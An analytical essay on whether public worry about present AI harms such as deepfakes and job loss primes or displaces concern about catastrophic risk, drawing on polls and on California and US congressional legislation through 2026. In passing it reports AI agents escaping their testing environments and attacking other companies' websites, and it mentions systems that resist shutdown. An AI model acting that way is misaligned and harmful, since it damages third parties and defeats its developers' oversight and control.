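The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that present harms and catastrophe, which this discussion has so far treated separately, may not be separate. People who discuss existential risk usually imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system overpowering humanity. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative kind, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock that it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

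The harms matter more together than separately because each can make the others worse. They can combine into a serious crisis without any single AI system becoming very powerful or turning against anyone. Suppose deepfakes have taught people to distrust genuine news, and job losses have left the government short of tax revenue. Criminals then use AI to shut down the banks for a week. People don't believe the official instructions, the government can't afford to help them, and a crisis that should have lasted a week turns into riots.

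If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who campaigns against deepfakes may already be working to reduce existential risk. Public attention that shifted from runaway AI to deepfakes would then still be on part of the same problem, so displacement would matter less.

But societies also repair damage, as when newspapers learn to check videos and banks learn to check voices. The argument requires AI to do damage faster than institutions can repair it. If institutions can repair six units a year, five units of damage leave nothing to accumulate, while seven add one unit each year. Even a terrible collapse needn't lead to extinction or a permanent loss of human control, since people have rebuilt after wars and famines.

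Accumulative risk doesn't make decisive risk any less likely. A law against deepfakes could slow the accumulation but do nothing to stop a system from escaping its operators. Someone who thinks a sudden loss of control is the bigger danger can accept Kasirzadeh's argument and still object when deepfakes get all the attention.

Polls about extinction alone may miss many people who fear a gradual loss of control but don't connect it to extinction. In YouGov's March 2025 survey, 47% of Americans were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, but only 14% were very concerned about AI ending the human race.

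### Whether people who worry about one AI harm worry about others

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey in which 1,330 American adults rated their worry about eight possible outcomes of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The outcomes included losing a satisfying job, fake photos and audio in an election, police algorithms that lead to over-policing of certain communities, and robots becoming conscious. Fake election material worried people most, with almost 40% "extremely concerned".

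The eight answers were consistent enough for Palm and colleagues to combine them into one scale, with an alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people and normally lies between 0 and 1. An alpha of 0.87 means, roughly, that people's totals on these questions would correlate at about 0.87 with their totals on eight more questions of the same kind.

Alpha depends on both the number of questions and how strongly the answers correlate. If the answers to each question vary by about the same amount, the formula is:

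alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. With eight questions and an alpha of 0.87, r is about 0.46. People who worry more than average about fake election material therefore also tend to worry more than average about losing their jobs to AI, but there are many exceptions.

A high alpha doesn't prove that all eight worries are one worry. Suppose four of the questions are about present harms and four are about future robots. If answers correlate at 0.8 within each set but only 0.2 between the sets, the average is again 0.46 and alpha is again 0.87, even though worry about the present only weakly predicts worry about the future.

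Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied latent class analysis to answers that 5,255 Americans gave to Pew in August 2024. This method assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups and identifies the groups that best explain people's patterns of answers. Six of the nine questions were about particular harms, including bias, impersonation and job loss. The other three were about excitement, trust and regulation.

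| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six harms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often "not too" or "not at all" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about all six |

Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans do not lie along a single continuum from low to high concern, but the table looks a lot like one. About nine-tenths of people belong to groups whose typical answer is the same for all six questions about harms, and these groups differ mainly in how strong that answer is. No group worries about jobs but not bias, or about impersonation but not jobs.

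Other details also fit a continuum. If the four groups were real and fully explained how the answers were related, then among people in the same group, an answer about one harm would not help predict an answer about another. But for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, the answers were still related within groups. Rafe and colleagues attribute this partly to questions that share the same answer scale, but it would also happen if they had divided a continuous range of worry into four groups. The fit also kept improving as they tried more groups, up to the maximum of seven, as one would expect from dividing a continuous range more finely.

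People differed in trust as well as in how much they worried. The Moderate Skeptics trusted AI drivers less, relative to human drivers, than the Extreme Alarm group did.

The Extreme Alarm group also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious than the other groups did, and reported the most road rage. Some people therefore seem to worry more about everything, or at least to choose stronger answers in surveys. This tendency could explain much of the correlation between AI worries without any cause specific to AI.

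Neither analysis included a question about extinction, but YouGov's March 2025 survey did. In that survey, 85% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about deepfakes and 37% about AI ending the human race. Even if everyone concerned about extinction was also concerned about deepfakes, 56% of the people concerned about deepfakes would not be concerned about extinction. If deepfakes prime concern about extinction, they haven't done so for most people who worry about deepfakes.

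### Opposite patterns in the same three people

One worry can displace another even when the two are strongly correlated. Suppose three people rate each worry from 0 to 10 in March and again in October, after a summer of deepfake scandals.

| | Deepfakes, March | Deepfakes, October | Extinction, March | Extinction, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Priya | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

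In both March and October, the people who worried more about deepfakes also worried more about extinction, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Yet between the two months, all three people became more worried about deepfakes and less worried about extinction. The correlations stayed high because Priya is a more anxious person than Nadia, and the difference between them is much bigger than the change in either.

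A researcher who interviewed the three people only in March would correctly report that the two worries go together. But she would be wrong about all three if she then predicted that a deepfake scandal would make them more afraid of extinction. Palm and colleagues and Rafe and colleagues each surveyed people only once, so their results can't distinguish priming from displacement.

### What repeated polls show

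Repeated polls at least show whether different worries rise in the same months. But few exist, because most surveys of opinion on AI are taken only once, as Our World in Data points out. The table combines questions that YouGov, Pew and Quinnipiac asked Americans more than once.

The 2023 extinction figures come from two YouGov surveys, one of 20,810 adults in April (YouGov, 2023) and one of 1,989 in November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the late 2024 figure, and YouGov (2025) gives the changes between March and June 2025. The most recent answers about work come from YouGov (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and Pew Research Center (2026). The April 2025 figure for harm in daily life is inferred from the 11-point rise reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

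| Question and answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov) | 46% (Apr), 43% (Nov) | 36% (Nov–Dec) | 37% (Mar), 43% (Jun) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Very concerned about "the spread of misleading video and audio deep fakes" (YouGov) | – | – | 58% (Mar), 63% (Jun) | – |
| Workers very or somewhat concerned that AI will cost them their job, hours or pay (YouGov) | 35% (Jul) | 35% (Mar), 34% (Aug) | 35% (Jun) | 36% (Mar–Apr) |
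| Workers very or somewhat concerned that AI "may make your job obsolete" (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 24% (May) | – | 21% (Apr) | 30% (Mar) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years (Pew Research Center) | – | 64% (Aug) | – | 71% (Jun) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% (Jul–Aug) | 51% (Aug) | 50% (Jun) | 52% (Jun) |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | 44% (Apr) | 55% (Mar), 53% (Sep) |

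The clearest joint rise came between March and June 2025, when concern about extinction rose by 6 points and the share of people very concerned about deepfakes rose by 5. This is consistent with priming or a general rise in unease, but not with displacement, in which one concern would fall as the other rose.

But the rise may be partly due to chance. Each survey had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so a change has to reach nearly 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Several other worries, such as dependence on technology and a loss of face-to-face contact, also rose by 5 points, but this isn't independent confirmation because the same people answered all the questions. If the June sample happened to include a few more anxious people, all the worries would have risen together.

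Workers' concern about their own jobs wasn't part of the joint rise either. It stayed at about 35% in all five surveys, while concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024 and then recovered. So a rise in worry about losing work to AI can't have displaced the fear of extinction in 2023 and 2024.

One figure does look like a trade-off, although it measures what workers expect rather than how much they worry. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, when fear of extinction had recovered. But workers were just as concerned about their own jobs as before, and by the spring of 2026 the share was back up to 41%.

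Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who told Pew they expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 7 points, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only 1. If unease about jobs spread easily to AI in general, the second share should have risen more. But the second question can miss growing concern, because someone who was already more concerned than excited can become far more worried without changing their answer.

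Quinnipiac and YouGov also found different trends among workers. In Quinnipiac's polls, concern about a job becoming obsolete rose by 9 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while in YouGov's, concern about losing a job, hours or pay rose by only 1 point between June 2025 and the following spring. The questions are similar, so a change of a few points in any one series deserves little weight.

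The wording of the extinction question is ambiguous, as a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out. "How concerned are you about the possibility" could mean how worried you are, given how likely you think extinction is, or how bad you think it would be. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely but terrible could choose almost any answer.

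YouGov found that concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups presumably heard about deepfakes and layoffs in those years, so exposure to present harms alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Liberals might have become more worried because they came to associate AI companies with politicians they dislike and trusted the companies less, but these figures can't confirm that.

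The split may also be recent. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about 16 AI issues. Its statistical model, which also included characteristics such as sex and spirituality, explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern.

### Before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the risk of human extinction from AI suddenly got a lot of news coverage. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher who had worked with Coxon days later put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. News organisations around the world reported the estimate.

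The extinction warnings would be a good natural experiment if pollsters had asked the same people about extinction, deepfakes, jobs and bias in August and again in late September. This would mainly test whether talk of extinction affects concern about present harms, but it could also show whether people who were already worried about present harms reacted more strongly to the warnings. If present harms prime concern about catastrophic risk, these people should have reacted more strongly, because they already had reasons to distrust AI and its developers. They should have reacted less if worrying about present harms had used up their capacity for concern.

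Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after the resignation. At the end of the month, a Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

These figures can't be compared directly with YouGov's from June 2025, when 43% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, so the difference doesn't show that the warnings had an enormous effect. A threat to human survival is a broader idea than the end of the human race. YouGov also let respondents say they weren't sure, and 15% had done so in March 2025, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. The October 2025 figure of 53% is no better as a baseline for the 63%, unless both polls asked the same question, because many people could fear that AI might end humanity without thinking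 it likely.

Quinnipiac repeated one relevant question. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. Daily harms are mostly present harms, so the alarm about extinction apparently didn't make people much more or less concerned about present harms. But the surveys were six months apart, so a fall after the resignation could have cancelled out a rise over the summer.

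CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried that it would take jobs. They wanted to slow its development rather than stop it.

British opinion moved in the same direction as the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings. YouGov (2023) had reported a similar shift, a 10-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival. ChatGPT became famous and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction that year, so either could have caused the rise.

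A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) may be the best baseline for the events of September 2026. The center asked roughly 1,300 American adults the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July. Comparing a third round in the autumn with the first two would show whether opinion changed more after the resignation than it normally does between surveys.

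### What the polls can't show about cause

Even if every worry had risen together from 2023 to 2026, the cause could have been that AI systems became much more capable, giving people better reasons to fear for both their jobs and their survival.

People's general attitudes can also produce several worries at once. Palm and colleagues found that people were more concerned about AI if they thought scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing new applications, and less concerned if they used tools such as ChatGPT. If the first attitude became more common, worries about deepfakes, jobs and conscious robots could all rise without one priming another.

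Averages can also hide displacement completely. Suppose half the public becomes 3 points more worried about deepfakes and 1 point less worried about extinction, while the other half becomes 3 points more worried about extinction and 1 point less worried about deepfakes. Both averages would rise by 1 point, even though everyone became less worried about one of the two. Most of these polls use a new sample each time, so they can't rule this out.

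The surveys are also three months or a year apart, which is too infrequent to show which worry rose first. If deepfakes prime concern about extinction, worry about deepfakes should rise before concern about extinction does. The best test would be a deepfake scandal in a month with no news about runaway AI.

Pollsters could cheaply test for one kind of displacement by changing the order of their questions. In March 2025, YouGov asked about extinction only after people had rated their concern about deepfakes, bias, lost jobs and 12 other harms. Rating those harms first may have lowered concern about extinction by making it look speculative, or raised it by making people more uneasy in general. Asking a random half of respondents about extinction first would show which effect was stronger.

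## Whether acting on one AI harm reduces action on others

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed more than a dozen bills on AI, several of them against deepfakes, and vetoed one meant to prevent catastrophes. The single-action bias, in which people respond to a worry by taking one step and then stopping, is a claim about individuals. California's decisions resemble it, but a state can stop or keep going for reasons that no individual has.

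### From a worried person to a legislature

In Weber's explanation, people stop after one step because it relieves their worry. Legislators and their voters can feel this relief too, so a deepfake law could leave them calmer about AI in general and less keen on a law about catastrophic risk.

Legislatures also have staff and lobbyists who keep reminding them of other harms. A senator who has voted for a deepfake law still hears from campaigners who work only on catastrophic risk. But when a woman has agreed on a code word with her father, nobody is paid to remind her about the limit on his bank transfers.

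Passing one law can also make a second less likely to pass, even if nobody has become less worried. Suppose a chamber has 100 members and a bill needs 51 votes. Eighty members want a deepfake law, but only 45 want safety rules for the most powerful AI models. Another ten mildly dislike the safety rules but would accept them to get the deepfake law. A bill that combines the two passes with at least 55 votes. If the deepfake law passes on its own first, those ten have no reason to accept the safety rules, which then fail with 45 votes.

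### Substitution and stepping stones

According to the substitution account, a law against a present harm takes the place of a law on catastrophic risk. Politicians can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, so voters stop pressing them, and the politicians have less reason to fight AI companies over anything harder.

According to the stepping-stone account, acting on one AI harm makes action on others more likely. A first law gives officials a reason to learn about AI, provides definitions that later bills can reuse, and brings together campaigners and legislators who may collaborate again.

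| | Substitution | Stepping stone |
|---|---|---|
| How politicians use the first law | As a reason not to pass another | As a model for the next one |
| Who works on the next law | Few of the people behind the first | Many of the people behind the first |
| What the next law contains | Little from the first | The first law's definitions, offices and procedures |
| When the next law passes | After a new shock, if at all | Once the first law is in place, even in a quiet year |

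A second law doesn't refute the substitution account, because it might have come sooner or been stronger without the first. A long delay between the two laws doesn't refute the stepping-stone account either, because hiring staff and finding allies takes time.

### California's deepfake laws and the veto of SB 1047

California is a good place to look for both effects because it has acted on both kinds of harm several times.

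| Date | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom signs bills on deepfakes, privacy and health care | He vetoes SB 1047 and appoints a group of experts |
| September 2025 | – | He signs SB 53 |
| October 2025 | He signs bills on chatbots and children's safety, and vetoes a stricter one | – |
| September 2026 | He signs bills on AI at work, deepfakes and watermarks | He signs a bill on independent safety assessments and asks for advice on a "kill switch" |
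| November 2026 | – | A state agency recommends mandatory standards and a power to shut models down |

California Governor Newsom's office reported in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that he had signed 17 AI bills in the 30 days before the veto, but its own list has 18. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also counts 18 AI laws for that year. One of the bills made it a crime to distribute realistic fake sexual images of someone that cause them serious distress. Another required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content around an election.

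SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut their models down, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. It would also have clarified their legal liability for harm.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's design. He argued that it overlooked smaller models, might hold back innovation, and imposed strict standards on large systems even when people used them for basic tasks. He could have made all of these objections even if California had never passed a deepfake law.

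But Newsom also mentioned that he had just signed "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks". His office announced the veto and the 17 bills in the same press release, as the substitution account would predict, since the bills made the veto easier to defend. Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* complained the next day that someone who didn't know better might think the future was safe.

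The deepfake bills did not necessarily cause the veto. Newsom had warned earlier that summer, before he signed them, that overregulation could hurt the state's AI industry (Insurance Journal, 2024). The legislature also passed the deepfake bills and SB 1047 in the same session, so acting on deepfakes didn't stop it from acting on catastrophic risk.

Newsom also left the subject open. He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he asked a group of experts to study the most advanced models and recommend rules. But politicians sometimes appoint experts to postpone a decision, and a veto message is weak evidence of what he privately thought because it is a public justification.

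He made the substitution argument most clearly against SB 1047 itself. He warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security", which amounts to saying that a flawed law on catastrophic risk might take the place of a better one.

### What led to SB 53

Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and lets companies and the public report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Kuang describes it as a compromise that requires transparency instead of giving the state control. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents such as 50 or more deaths, or theft or damage of more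 than a billion dollars.

The deepfake laws did not stop SB 53 from passing, which rules out the strongest form of the substitution account, that acting on deepfakes would end action on other AI harms. The deepfake laws may still have delayed and weakened that action, because SB 53 came a year later than SB 1047 would have and requires less.

There is little evidence that deepfake laws make it easier to act on other AI harms. Two bills that Newsom signed in 2024 may have helped later legislation, but neither was about deepfakes. One gave California law a uniform definition of AI, which later bills could use. The other required the Office of Emergency Services to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties, and SB 53 later made the same office responsible for incident reports. The state's work on infrastructure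 had already begun with an executive order in 2023.

There is better evidence that concern about present harms brought support for action on catastrophic risk. More than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. They argued that children would be safer today if social media had started out with basic guardrails like these. The groups used a familiar harm to argue for a law on catastrophic risk, although that harm came from social media, not AI.

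The clearest precursor to SB 53 was SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. He wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and at the time of the veto he appointed experts, who published their report in June 2025. SB 53 builds on their recommendations. SB 1047 therefore probably contributed more to SB 53 than all the deepfake bills did.

In the release about the experts' report, the Governor of California (2025) listed the deepfake laws under the heading "Staying ahead of threats" and presented them alongside plans for more regulation. Politicians would use a heading like that if the substitution account were true, but his office did not offer the laws as a reason to avoid more regulation.

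### A governor who prefers mild laws

A simpler explanation for most of this record is that Newsom tends to sign AI bills that developers can accept and veto those they can't, whichever harm the bills address. In October 2025 he signed bills on age verification, companion chatbots, and suicide and self-harm, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025). But he vetoed a tougher bill on AI and children and others that would have imposed harsh new penalties on technology platforms, as Gizmodo's *Gavin Newsom Seeks to Rein In the AI Wild West* reported. If he had been using laws on present harms as a substitute for laws on catastrophe, he would have had little reason to veto the strictest bills on present harms.

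Many of the 2024 deepfake bills also placed little burden on AI developers. They applied to political committees, social media platforms and people who make fake sexual images, whereas SB 1047 applied to the developers.

The same preference for mild laws was still visible in early September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. The law sets up independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, but the scheme is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both this bill and a companion bill on AI auditors.

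Governor Newsom then became much less cautious. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments and attacked other companies' websites, and Jacob Coxon's resignation had just set off a panic about extinction. On 18 September, Newsom asked in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) for advice on requiring a kill switch and having outsiders verify companies' safety frameworks. Both ideas resemble parts of the bill he had vetoed.

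Two months later the state's Government Operations Agency recommended going further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, which are not yet law, California would set safety standards for every AI company, could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its successors.

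The substitution account predicts that governments act on catastrophic risk only after a new shock. The stricter proposals did follow one, but almost any theory of politics predicts that governments act after a shock. The order also calls for ways to strengthen the frameworks and incident reports that SB 53 had introduced, as the stepping-stone account predicts, but both SB 53 and the order concern catastrophic risk.

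There is also little sign that California neglected present harms once it turned to catastrophe. On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed laws that stop employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone, make them disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and strengthen protection against deepfakes, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). These laws are weak evidence about the effect of that month's panic, because California's legislature normally finishes passing bills by the end of August in even-numbered years. A better test would be how many bills on present harms its members introduce and pass in 2027.

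### Deepfakes and catastrophic risk in Congress

Federal action looks more like substitution. In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk.

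An easy bill will usually pass before a hard one, even if the easy bill does nothing to block the other. The House approved the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and hardly anyone wanted to defend fake nude pictures. Rules for the most powerful AI models face opposition from people who think the rules would slow American companies down.

Opponents cite those costs or question whether the danger exists. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. If substitution were at work, one would expect at least some opponents to argue that Congress had already acted on AI, though they could believe this without saying so.

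There is also slight evidence that acting on one AI harm can lead to action on another. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the Take It Down Act in the Senate, and in September 2026 they were negotiating a bill on AI safety. Having passed one law together may have helped them start on another, but Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, so he would probably have been involved anyway.

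In their talks, senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). By 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the parties had not agreed on a bill and that he was frustrated (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

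*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the same draft would have overridden state AI laws. Such an override is the most direct way for action on catastrophe to reduce action on present harms. Depending on its wording, a federal law meant to stop dangerous models could cancel a state law that protects job applicants from biased software, even if voters and senators cared about biased software as much as ever.

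According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, three newer proposals avoid this problem. None overrides stronger state laws, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

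These proposals could reuse little of what the Take It Down Act put in place. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act's removal rule, but the new bills name a different regulator, so any staff the commission has trained work in the wrong agency. Their experience is in getting images removed, which is little help in judging whether a model can help someone make nerve gas.

### Why a few cases can't settle it

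California and Congress are only two cases, and nobody can test whether SB 1047 would have become law in 2024 without the deepfake laws. Comparing states that have deepfake laws with those that don't would help, but it could easily mislead.

Here are invented figures for 50 states, some with legislatures that are very active on technology and some without.

| | States with a deepfake law | Of these, later pass a law on catastrophic risk | States without a deepfake law | Of these, later pass a law on catastrophic risk |
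|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very active on technology | 18 | 6 (33%) | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| Less active | 10 | 0 (0%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| All states | 28 | 6 (21%) | 22 | 2 (9%) |

Within each group of similar states, those with a deepfake law are less likely to go on to pass a law on catastrophic risk. In the bottom row, states with a deepfake law are more than twice as likely to do so, but active legislatures pass more laws of every kind, so this isn't evidence that one law leads to the other.

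This is a danger in California's case. According to CSET, the state's 2024 AI laws continue a longer history of regulating technology, so its legislature might well have passed laws on both kinds of harm even if neither made the other easier to pass. The real numbers are also smaller than the invented ones. Kuang names only Illinois and New York as having laws similar to SB 53, and with so few cases, one governor's opinions can change the result.

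### Campaigns that join present and catastrophic harms

Campaigners have to choose which harms to work on, and some have switched from one to another. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain, pushed for a ban on deepfakes in 2024 and then turned to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff had gained practice at persuading politicians to act on AI, which suggests that work on one harm can help with work on another. But they can't spend the same hours on both, so the group's own effort did move from deepfakes to superintelligence.

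Other groups have formed alliances. According to the California State Senate, SB 1047's co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which warns of catastrophe, and Economic Security California Action. The second group works mainly on economic issues, so the bill appealed to more than just people who fear extinction.

In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sued five AI developers to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. Public Citizen had earlier campaigned against deepfakes in elections. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, which largely protect customers and competitors. It also cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

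Whether an alliance pools attention or divides it depends mostly on what it asks for. A court order halting the development of more powerful models could please both people who fear extinction and people who fear for their jobs. It would not help a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because the software that made it already exists. An alliance that also campaigned for her would have to divide its time, and its members might disagree about when to settle.

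Shared language can hide such differences. When Newsom signed the workplace laws in September 2026, the head of California's federation of labour unions praised them for ensuring human oversight of AI. She meant that a person should review a decision to fire someone. A researcher who fears catastrophe would use the same words about shutting down a system that resists shutdown. Using the same phrase may help the two recruit each other's supporters, but a law that meets one's demands may not address the other's at all.

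### Which harms to stress

Weber advised scientists and policymakers to think of the risks they wanted to keep in the public's mind as a portfolio. A campaigner who raises the alarm about one risk should also consider what happens to concern about the others.

The advice is sensible, but the best message depends on how much each risk matters. Suppose one message raises worry about catastrophe by 0.6 points but lowers worry about deepfakes by 0.2 and about bias by 0.1. Another raises worry about catastrophe and deepfakes by 0.3 each and leaves worry about bias unchanged. If a point of worry counts equally for every risk, the second message is better, with a total of 0.6 against 0.3. If a point of worry about catastrophe counts five times as much, the first is better, with 2.7 against 1.8. Two campaigners who agree about a message's effects could therefore disagree about whether to send it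 because they weigh the risks differently.

Weber based her advice on the finite pool of worry, for which the evidence is weak. The advice makes more sense when applied to attention, because newspapers and legislatures can handle only so many issues at once.

Campaigners who mainly want to reduce catastrophic risk have a decent case for leading with present harms. Many people know someone who has lost work to AI or received a fake call, and Weber thinks such experience worries people more than statistics do. Messages about jobs and children also did better than messages about extinction in tests by Trippenbach and colleagues. People who care about children's safety have already helped pass a law on catastrophic risk in California.

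The main objection is that people who worry about a harm will want remedies for that harm. A parent who joins a campaign because of chatbots may leave once the legislature has made chatbots safer for children. In the example of the 100 legislators, the unpopular law could have passed only if combined with the popular one. A campaign that leads with deepfakes may instead produce a separate deepfake law, leaving the safety rules without a majority. Supporters may also feel misled if they find out that the campaigners were mainly worried about something else.

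It is also less clear than it used to be that people need to be introduced gradually to catastrophic AI risks. Weber thought global warming failed to frighten people partly because it seemed gradual and controllable. The hazards that frighten people most, such as nerve gas attacks and reactor accidents, seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. An AI system escaping its operators fits that description very well. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their tests in October 2025, almost a year before the rogue agents and Coxon's resignation. Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm about catastrophic harms, and Solender reports that the doomsday warnings revived several bills in Congress.

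Such alarm may not last. In Weber's account, people give too little weight to rare events until one happens and too much just afterwards, so concern based on experience rises and falls with the news. Campaigners who rely on fear of catastrophe would need to get their laws passed before the fear fades. Even in September 2026, the Senate talks stalled within weeks.

If campaigners lead with present harms, they should choose ones whose remedies also reduce catastrophic risk, and be open about what a narrower law would not address. In the carbon tax experiments, support for the tax recovered when people learned how little the cheap alternative would achieve. Telling voters about the limits of a deepfake law could similarly keep them interested in rules for the most powerful models.

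The attacks by rogue AI agents are a better choice than deepfakes. They had real victims and happened because developers failed to control their systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited them when they pressed for a vote on a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. Requiring companies to report such attacks would help the next business that an AI system breaks into, and the government would learn from the reports whether these systems were becoming harder to control.
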